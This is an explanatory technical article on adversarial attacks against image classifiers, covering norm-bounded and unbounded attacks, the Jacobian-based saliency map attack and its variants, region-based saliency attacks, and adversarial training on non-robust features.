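# Adversarial attacks that change only salient features without a small size limit, and training on them

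## Adversarial examples, size limits and salient features

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class stays the same. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a near-identical copy that it labels "turtle". Most methods for making such images change every pixel slightly and keep each change below a small fixed limit. Other attacks have no such limit and mainly change whatever most influences the classifier's output, which may be a few pixels, a region of the picture or a feature inside the network. There is no single standard attack of this kind, so the evidence comes from several lines of work that use different methods and often different terms. Their shared question is what a classifier learns from training on such images, particularly whether it comes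 to rely on features that predict the class well but break under small changes.

### Classifiers and gradients

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters and written $\theta$. Its input is a picture represented as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image, here on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a common test set in this field, contains small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes one raw score, or logit, per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

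Training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter or pixel value increases. Each training step computes the gradient for the parameters and changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the pixel values, and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

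A linear classifier makes the geometry easy to see. Suppose there are two classes and the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with the sign of $f$ as the label. The decision boundary is the flat surface where $f = 0$, the gradient of the score is $w$ everywhere, and $w$ stands at right angles to that surface. The shortest way across from an image $x_0$ therefore runs straight along $w$, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give it in closed form:

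$$r_* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Its length is the distance from the image to the boundary. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula holds only approximately and only near the image, but nearly every gradient attack is based on the same idea.

### How large is a change?

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measure the size of $\delta$, the changed image minus the original, with the formula $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The choice of $p$ determines what is measured. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many pixels changed, though some papers count the three colour values of a pixel separately. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the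 count the same.

Two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture are useful to work out by hand. One adds 8/255 to every value, which is hard to notice, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

| Measure | Add 8/255 to all 3,072 values | Turn one black pixel white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2. The single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞ and a thousand times smaller in ℓ0. A change to all or nearly all pixels, like the first, is called a dense perturbation, and one like the second is called a sparse perturbation. Carlini and Wagner say that none of these measures perfectly matches human judgments of similarity.

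A norm ball is the set of all changes whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. A bounded attack can only make changes inside a small norm ball in pixel space.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard bounded attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It starts from a random point in the ball around the original image $x$ and repeats one update:

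$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value at the current image, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the image back into the allowed set $S$. For an ℓ∞ ball this amounts to clipping: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the edge of its interval. A second clip, which Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, build into the same operation, keeps the values between 0 and 1. (Carlini and Wagner use the name "projected gradient descent" for that second clip alone, with no ball at all, so the same words can describe quite different attacks.)

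Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image can have thousands of pixels, and each change increases the loss. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of the attack, reduced that accuracy to 6.4% with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst point in the ball by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Later results cast some doubt on this. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) reports that switching between loss functions during a single run beat the single-loss versions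 on all 25 defended models tested. Any figure for robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a named attack, looks too high if the attack is weak. For that reason, researchers had by 2022 largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks, as the first test for a new ℓp defence.

### What "unbounded" can mean

A small $\varepsilon$ is a simple way to guarantee that an attacked image still shows its true class. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which fools every classifier but shows nothing about its robustness. Much smaller changes can also obscure the class. Bouniot and colleagues found that PGD's changes to CIFAR-10 images were barely detectable at 16/255 but made the class hard to recognise at 30/255. An attack without a fixed small $\varepsilon$ in pixel space, which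 is unbounded in the broad sense, needs another way to ensure that the true class survives, and researchers have used three.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that works. Bouniot and colleagues use "unbounded" for exactly this group; Antoniou and colleagues call it "minimum-norm". Carlini and Wagner solve

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

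where $f$ (no longer the linear score above) drops to zero or below as soon as the logit of the attacker's chosen class is the highest. The constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets against size. A search over $c$ looks for the smallest value that still succeeds, because a large one makes the optimiser rush for the wrong label and ignore the distance. DeepFool goes back to the linear formula: it treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to where the boundary would be, and repeats until the label flips. No one sets $\varepsilon$ in advance, yet the results are tiny. For GoogLeNet, a network for the much larger ImageNet photographs, the average DeepFool change had an ℓ2 size of 0.19% of the image's own. In one extreme case Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. "Unbounded" in this sense says nothing about largeness.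 These changes are usually smaller than those of PGD, which tends to spend its whole budget.

Attacks on a few pixels make large changes to those pixels. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) sets an ℓ0 bound on the number of changed pixels, $\|\delta\|_0 \le d$, but lets each pixel change by any amount that gives a valid colour. A one-pixel attack on a grey image searches along lines parallel to the axes of the input space, while PGD searches a small box around the image. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel fooled three networks on between 22.6% and 35.2% of the pictures. The idea has since spread to other fields, and the bibliography of *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers topics from digital pathology to quantum key distribution.

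The broadest kind of adversarial example is the "unrestricted" one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an ordinary adversarial example as a misclassified image that lies within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified test image with the same true label. An unrestricted one is any legitimate image whose true label differs from the classifier's output, so unrestricted examples include all the ordinary ones. They generated digits from scratch with a neural network and kept those that a target classifier got wrong. Their targets included classifiers with a mathematical certificate against small changes. For the stronger of two such defences, the certificate guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool the classifier on at most 5.8% of images. Human labellers confirmed 88.8% of the generated digits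 that fooled this classifier as the intended digit. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only small changes to existing images.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. Human judges, rather than closeness to a known image, determined the true class. Later unrestricted attacks recolour objects, swap textures or edit an image through a generative model. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) add that an attack can strictly limit changes to a learned internal representation and still count as unrestricted, because the pixels can change by any amount.

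### What "salient" can mean

The word "salient" is also used loosely. In its most common technical use, it describes a pixel with a steep slope, meaning that a small change to the pixel changes the network's output a lot. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) builds its adversarial saliency maps from these slopes. "Salient" can also describe a region of the picture that scores high in a heat map of the network's attention or of its evidence for a class. It can also describe an internal feature with a strong activation, meaning a number computed partway through the network that is high for this image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) takes the activations in the next-to-last layer as the features a network uses, because the final decision is a linear function of them.

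The most active features may not be the most influential. In the last linear step, a feature's influence on a logit is its weight, while its activation is its current value. A feature can be strongly active and have a weight near zero, in which case removing it does very little. Slopes have a different weakness, which is that they describe small changes, and an unbounded attack may make large ones. For one common loss, Carlini and Wagner found that the average slope was about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, about half a million times steeper. The target logit, by contrast, rose almost linearly along the straight line from the original to the adversarial image (correlation above 0.9). A map of influential pixels is therefore probably more reliable when it is computed from the logits. However, this evidence covers only the short distances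 of smallest-change attacks, and may not hold when a pixel jumps from black to white.

The features that stand out to a person differ from those the network is most sensitive to. Fazlija and colleagues note that a background wall looks natural in many colours, while a face or a sky looks natural in only a few. Some attacks exploit this by recolouring the wall, deliberately making changes where people are least likely to notice them, regardless of the network's gradients there.

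### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues supply the definitions that make the central question precise. They take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and call any function $f$ from images to real numbers a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. "How furry is this picture" would qualify, and so would a faint pattern that nobody can see. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the true label:

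$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker may make to each image, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can therefore make the feature's average correlation with the label negative.

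Whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$, the set of changes the attacker may make. Two made-up features of a grey image with 1,024 pixels show this. Both have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. The first is the sum of all the pixels with a weight of 0.1 each, and the second uses a single pixel, of average brightness 0.5, with a weight of 4. If an attacker can shift every pixel by up to 8/255, the sum's correlation falls by about $0.1 \times 1{,}024 \times 0.031 \approx 3.2$ (a little less if some pixels are already at the end of their range), which takes it far below zero. The single-pixel feature's correlation falls by only 0.13 and stays positive. If the attacker can instead change one pixel by any amount, the outcome reverses. The sum's correlation falls by at most 0.1, but the attacker can set the single-pixel feature to −2 for every image of class +1 and to +2 for the rest.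 Each feature is robust under one attack and non-robust under the other, so the term "non-robust feature" has no meaning unless the permitted changes are specified.

Real networks seem to show the same dependence. Brown and colleagues remark that a defence against small changes to all pixels does not protect against small rotations. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist the one-pixel attack, and vice versa. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) reports that networks behave differently under ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks and concludes that ℓ∞ robustness may not be enough to judge a network.

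Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the definitions. Adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. They argue that their relabelling experiments, in which they trained a new model on adversarial examples with the attacker's labels, rule out this explanation for the features they found.

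### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs with their true labels, and recomputing the attack as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the parameters on the attacked copies. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

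On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and seven PGD steps per image, the adversarially trained network reached a clean accuracy (on unchanged images) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against the same seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the inner attack. With a large $\varepsilon$, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

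This formula does not suit an unbounded attack well. If $S$ contains every valid image, the inner maximum is a perfect picture of a turtle with the label "whale", and the network trains on a wrong label. Another constraint has to replace $\varepsilon$, perhaps a cap on the number of changed pixels or a check that the image still shows its original class. A smallest-change attack avoids this problem but does not solve the inner maximisation, because its examples lie just across the decision boundary and do not maximise the loss over any fixed set.

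Ilyas and colleagues interpret the min-max objective as a way to keep a classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features. By their definitions, "non-robust" here can only mean non-robust to the changes used in training. For the two made-up features, training against one-pixel changes penalises the single-pixel feature heavily but barely penalises the sum over 1,024 pixels, even though the sum predicts well and breaks under a small dense change. It is harder to say whether a real network would behave the same way, because its features are nonlinear and share most of their parameters, and training against one kind of change may well reduce its response to others.

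## Changing the most influential pixels and regions

An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but each by any amount, has to choose them well. Papernot and colleagues built the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses the network's gradients to choose them. Later researchers changed its scoring rule, or selected a whole region of the image before changing pixels inside it. Several of the region attacks concentrate on salient features while again limiting each pixel to a small change.

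### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The attacker starts with an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the wrong label that the network should give. The first step is to compute the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every class's output for every pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and there are ten classes, which makes 7,840 slopes. The attacker reduces these to two numbers per pixel, the slope of the target class and the summed slopes of all the other classes:

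$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel is worth brightening if this raises the target and lowers the rest. The score is therefore

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the scores of all the pixels together make up the adversarial saliency map.

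Papernot and colleagues write the formula with the final probabilities but compute the slopes from the logits $Z$, because softmax produces extreme slopes that make the map less accurate. Another reason to use logits is that probabilities add up to one, so slopes computed from them would always give $b_i = -a_i$. The score would reduce to $a_i^2$, and the second condition would be redundant.

In practice the attacker scores pairs of pixels, adding up the slopes over the pair before multiplying:

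$$S_{p,q} = (a_p + a_q)\,|b_p + b_q| \quad \text{if } a_p + a_q > 0 \text{ and } b_p + b_q < 0$$

All other pairs score zero. The attacker sets both pixels of the best pair to full brightness, removes them from the search, computes a new Jacobian for the changed image and repeats the process. The loop ends when the network outputs the target label, when the limit on changed pixels is reached, or when no pixels are left to try. Another version darkens pixels instead and reverses the sign of both conditions.

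An invented image with four pixels shows what the pairs are for.

| Pixel | Target slope $a$ | Other classes' slope $b$ | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.06 |

Pixel 1 has the highest score, 0.20, when each pixel is scored alone. Pixel 2 scores 0 because brightening it also raises the outputs for the other classes, and pixel 3 scores 0 because brightening it lowers the target class's output. The six pairs have the following scores.

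| Pair | Sum of $a$ | Sum of $b$ | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 4 have the highest pair score, 0.60, which is more than twice the sum of their single scores. Pixel 1 provides most of the increase in the target class's output, and pixel 4 provides most of the decrease in the other classes' outputs. Pixels 2 and 3 each score zero alone but meet both conditions as a pair, because pixel 2 offsets pixel 3's negative effect on the target and pixel 3 offsets pixel 2's positive effect on the other classes. If the slopes stayed as they are, an attacker who scores single pixels would run out of candidates after pixels 1 and 4, while one who scores pairs could continue. Papernot and colleagues introduced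 pairs for this reason, since very few single pixels would meet both conditions. Larger groups would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

In the original experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. For each of 30,000 MNIST digits, they tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels (56 rounds, or 112 pixels). They succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and a higher cap hardly improved that rate. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and took less than a second. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later networks and datasets are much larger.

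Darkening pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler factor may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. When the attack brightened pixels, ones and sevens were among the easier digits to turn into other digits, and the hardest to produce from other digits. This is roughly what one would expect, since the attacker could add strokes but not remove them.

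They also ran the attack on a black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the brightened pixels formed a clearly recognisable digit. For at least those classes, then, the highest-scoring pixels partly trace the shape a person would read, and not only a pattern that people can't recognise. An attack allowed to change enough of these pixels could therefore start to draw the actual target digit.

### Variants of the scoring rule

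The sum $b$ counts every other class equally, so it can give weight to classes that don't matter to the attack. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that assigns a probability of 0.50 to class 1, 0.49 to class 2, 0.01 to class 3 and zero to all other classes. An attacker who wants class 2 only needs to overtake class 1, but JSMA also counts the slopes of classes whose probability is already zero and cannot fall further.

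Their weighted JSMA multiplies each competing class's slope by that class's current probability $F_k$. The justification comes from the slope of the log-probability of the target:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \log F_t = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

This formula weights each competitor by its probability, so the weighted sum is a better guide than the plain sum $b$ to what will raise the target's probability.

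Taylor JSMA corrects for pixels that are already bright by multiplying each slope by $1 - x_i$, the amount by which the pixel can still brighten. Suppose that pixel 1 in the four-pixel image has a brightness of 0.9 and the other three are black. If we ignore the probability weights, pixel 1's two slopes shrink to 0.05 and −0.04, and the score of pixels 1 and 4 falls from 0.60 to about 0.10. Taylor JSMA therefore picks pixels 2 and 4, which still score 0.20. Plain JSMA would pick pixels 1 and 4, even though pixel 1 can brighten by only 0.1.

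Combey and colleagues compared the three versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, again trying every wrong class and allowing at most 112 changed values per image. (On CIFAR-10 they count the three colour values of a pixel separately.)

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: values changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
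| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

JSMA's 87.3% success rate on MNIST is well below the original 97%. Combey and colleagues attribute this to the network, which classified 99.49% of the clean test digits correctly. Against a slightly less accurate network (98.94%), JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time. The variants were also somewhat faster. JSMA took 3,964 seconds to process 1,000 digits, while Taylor JSMA took 2,797, mainly because it needed fewer rounds.

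None of these attacks finds the smallest possible set of pixels. JSMA searches greedily and never reverses a change. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack instead narrows the set of pixels it changes by repeatedly dropping those that contribute least to the result. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed about 25 values. But it took an hour and a half to run on all nine targets for a single image, at least 54 times as long as the JSMA variants.

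JSMA also requires the attacker to choose the target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels in advance. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) removes both choices. Its non-targeted version lowers the score of the true class. Its maximal version scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, picks the best option, and records past changes so that it doesn't repeatedly brighten and darken the same pixel. The attacks had no cap on the number of pixels changed, so nearly all of them succeeded, and the number of changed values is a more useful measure than the success rate. It averaged 14.9 on MNIST, 18.7 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and 17.4 on CIFAR-10.

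The targeted attacks needed to change similar numbers of pixels, but only because Wiyatno and Xu counted the easiest target for each image, which an attacker would not know beforehand. Choosing the wrong direction can also increase the number of pixels changed. On a second Fashion-MNIST network, the targeted attack changed 17.5 pixels when it brightened them and 32.3 when it darkened them. The maximal version, which does not require choosing a direction, changed 18.8.

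The extra search is slow, and the probability weights seem to achieve most of the same gain in less time. In Combey and colleagues' test on 1,000 traffic signs, maximal JSMA had a success rate of 98.4% with 19.0 changed values and took 7,470 seconds. A non-targeted version of Taylor JSMA reached 96.9% with 15.9 changed values in 660 seconds.

Wiyatno and Xu also tested whether to compute the saliency map from the logits or from the softmax probabilities, and found that the better choice depended on the network. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, targeted JSMA changed 17.9 pixels with softmax slopes and 52.0 with logit slopes, contrary to the expectation that logits make the better map. This may be because softmax slopes weight each competing class by its probability, as the formula for the log-probability shows, while plain logit slopes do not.

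The result reversed on networks with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on softened probabilities and leaves the softmax slopes close to zero when the network is in use. Softmax-based JSMA fooled the MNIST network on 0.1% of images and the CIFAR-10 network on 4.5%, while logit-based JSMA fooled both on 100%. The defence shrank the slopes that softmax-based JSMA uses but didn't make the networks hard to fool, so anyone who tested it with that attack alone would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

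### The cost of scoring pairs

Every round of JSMA compares all pairs of input values, so the computation grows with the square of the number of values. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 4.7 million, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 11 billion. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers had largely abandoned the method because it required so much computation, not because the idea was flawed.

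FastJSMA replaces the Jacobian and the pair search with two gradients. The attacker uses the first mainly to lower the current class's score, though it can also raise the score of one chosen alternative. The second is for raising the scores of all the other classes at once. The attacker rescales the two gradients, adds them, and changes the pixels with the largest totals. The attacker tries several likely wrong classes in turn, rather than one fixed target, and stops at the first success.

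Addition makes the pair search unnecessary, because when a pair's score is the sum of its two pixels' scores, the best pair is the two highest-scoring pixels. In the four-pixel image, a simplified version of this total, $a - b$, gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so pixels 1 and 4 again rank highest. Gao and colleagues describe their formula as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, which seems too strong, because a pixel with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ scores higher than pixel 1 under the sum but zero under the product.

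Still, the two methods performed about equally well in tests. With eight changed pixels per CIFAR-10 image, FastJSMA fooled a ResNet-18 network on 44.0% of the images and non-targeted JSMA on 43.8%. Changing eight randomly chosen pixels gave 7.6%, which probably includes images the network already got wrong. FastJSMA took 339 microseconds per image and JSMA took 11,769. Weighted JSMA did better than both, at 51.6%, but was nearly as slow as JSMA. On ImageNet, FastJSMA fooled the network on 54.9% of the images by changing 196 pixels, while JSMA and weighted JSMA ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

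These rates are lower than the original 97%, but the attacks could change at most 0.78% of the pixels, compared with 14.5% originally. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit from two pixels to fifty on CIFAR-10, FastJSMA's success rate rose from 26.0% to 69.5%.

All of these attacks limit how many values change. They normally allow each value to move across its full range, so the attacks are unbounded. One exception is an option in Wiyatno and Xu's version that keeps every pixel within a chosen distance of its original value.

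### Choosing a region first

Single pixels and pairs can lie anywhere in the image, so the changes can look like scattered specks. Region attacks first locate the part of the image that supports the classification, then change only that part. Many use Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the network's evidence for a class. It uses the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids, each showing where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that grid's values, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

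Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, compute this map for the true class and keep only the values above a threshold. What remains is the "contributing feature region", which can have any shape. They rescale its values to add up to one and use them as a soft mask $\tilde{M}$, so that the strongest parts of the region can change the most. The attacker then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

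$$J = J_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{\|\delta \odot \tilde{M}\|_2}$$

where $J_{CE}$ is the classifier's loss, $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, and $\beta$ is 1. The second term is large when the perturbation is small, so it rewards restraint. In one of their examples, a photograph of a black swan becomes a "crampfish" (a kind of ray) with 70% confidence and no visible patch.

The attack by Qian and colleagues targets salient local regions but still limits the size of the changes. They state that their changes stay within a tiny bound, unlike those of sticker-like patch attacks, which can change the covered pixels by any amount.

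An image can also be divided into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) discusses a superpixel-guided attack by Dong and colleagues that uses a class activation map, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to choose the region to change. The attacker prepares the images on a substitute network and then tries them on the real target. This only works well if the two networks are similar, because both the map and the perturbation have to carry over. *Saliency Attack* doesn't say whether this attack limits how much each pixel may change, and confining the changes to a region doesn't imply that there is no limit.

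Their own attack is for the black-box setting, in which the attacker sees the network's outputs but cannot compute its gradients. A separate program, called a salient object detector, selects the region by marking the object that stands out in the picture. The attacker only assumes that what stands out visually also matters to the classifier.

The attacker divides the picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps the parts that lie on the object. For each block, the attacker tries adding 0.05 to every pixel and subtracting 0.05, and measures how the output changes. The attacker then splits the block with the largest effect into smaller and smaller blocks, down to single pixels if that keeps helping, before moving on to the next-best block. The ±0.05 is an ordinary ℓ∞ limit of about 13/255, so this attack is bounded too.

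Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with 10,000 queries per image. Their attack succeeded on 92.4% of images while changing 3.4% of the picture. Square Attack, a strong black-box method that changes nearly the whole picture, succeeded on 99.6%. When they confined Square Attack to the detected object, it still succeeded on 96.0% of images and changed 34.3% of the picture.

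They also varied the region while keeping the block search.

| Where the block search may look | Success | Share of picture changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected object | 93.6% | 3.8% | 1,958 |
| Whole picture | 95.5% | 4.2% | 2,563 |
| Everything except the object | 78.2% | 6.5% | 3,128 |

The object detector reduced the number of queries but did little to concentrate the changes, since searching the whole picture changed almost as few pixels. More surprisingly, small changes to the background alone fooled the classifier on more than three quarters of the images (last row). The visible object is therefore only a rough guide to where a network is sensitive, although it is a better place to attack than the background.

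Grad-CAM has a different weakness in that its maps are coarse. The last layer of a ResNet produces 7 by 7 grids for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so each cell stands for about a thousand pixels and interpolation fills in the rest. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) sharpens the map by feeding the network enlarged copies of the same picture, up to about 1,000 pixels wide. It resizes the grids and slopes to the original dimensions, averages each over all the copies, and multiplies the two averages cell by cell. The final map $\Psi$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

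They then add the map to PGD. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{J}(I_p, \ell_{ll}) + \beta\,\|p \odot (1 - \Psi)\|_2$$

where $p$ is the perturbation, $I_p$ is the perturbed image, $\ell_{ll}$ is the class that the network considered least likely for the clean picture, and $\beta$ is 50. The first term pulls the network towards that unlikely class. The second penalises changes in proportion to how unimportant a pixel is, so a pixel with $\Psi = 1$ changes at no cost and a pixel with $\Psi = 0$ pays the full price.

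Jalwana and colleagues report that, for ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet validation set, this reduced the norm of PGD's perturbation by 56.5% on average while the network's confidence in the wrong answer stayed at 99.99%. The main paper does not state which norm shrank, so the reduction is hard to interpret. If it was the ℓ2 norm, and both attacks changed each pixel they touched by the same amount, the reduction would mean changing about 19% as many pixels ($0.435^2 \approx 0.19$). A smaller ℓ∞ norm would not show whether the changes were concentrated in fewer pixels.

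A large drop in ℓ2 norm is also less remarkable than it sounds. Confining Square Attack to a third of the picture cut its average ℓ2 norm by 43%, from 25.4 to 14.6, which is about what you would expect from leaving the other pixels unchanged. The more informative part of the CAMERAS result is that the attack lost no strength. The CAMERAS objective lets salient pixels change freely, but the published examples use an ℓ∞ norm of 12/255, so they do not establish what the same map would achieve without a size limit.

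### Noisy maps, saturated pixels and stale maps

All these attacks depend on a map of the most influential pixels or regions, and that map can be wrong. Jalwana and colleagues note that slopes are extremely sensitive to small variations in the signal, so a slight change in one activation can greatly exaggerate its weight. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over each grid to suppress this noise, but this loses detail. CAMERAS instead averages over several sizes of the picture.

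The "pointing game", a standard test for such maps, checks whether the highest point of the map falls on the labelled object. For a ResNet-50 on photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, a map of plain pixel slopes passed 72.3% of the time, hardly better than always pointing at the centre of the picture (69.6%). Grad-CAM reached 90.4% and CAMERAS 94.2%. But the test measures agreement with human labels, so a map can fail either because the slopes are noisy or because it correctly shows that the network relies on the background. The second kind of failure is useful to an attacker, as Dai and colleagues' success with background pixels illustrates.

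The slope for a saturated pixel, one at or near the end of its range, can be misleading because it doesn't account for how far the pixel can still move. JSMA drops a pixel once it reaches the limit, but a pixel at 0.95 stays in the search with its full score. Taylor JSMA corrects this with the factor $1 - x_i$, which is the room left to brighten the pixel. An attack that darkens pixels has to use $x_i$ instead.

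A stale map is one that was accurate for an earlier version of the image. JSMA computes a new Jacobian after each pair, which keeps the map fresh between rounds, but within a round it uses a slope measured at one point to predict a jump across the whole range. Papernot and colleagues' own toy network shows how far off this can be. They trained it to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With one input at 1, raising the other from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is near 0, however, its slope is small, so a saliency map would rate it as unimportant even though setting it to 1 reverses the answer. (In this case the correct answer changes as well, so the result is not an adversarial example. The slope misleads all the same.)

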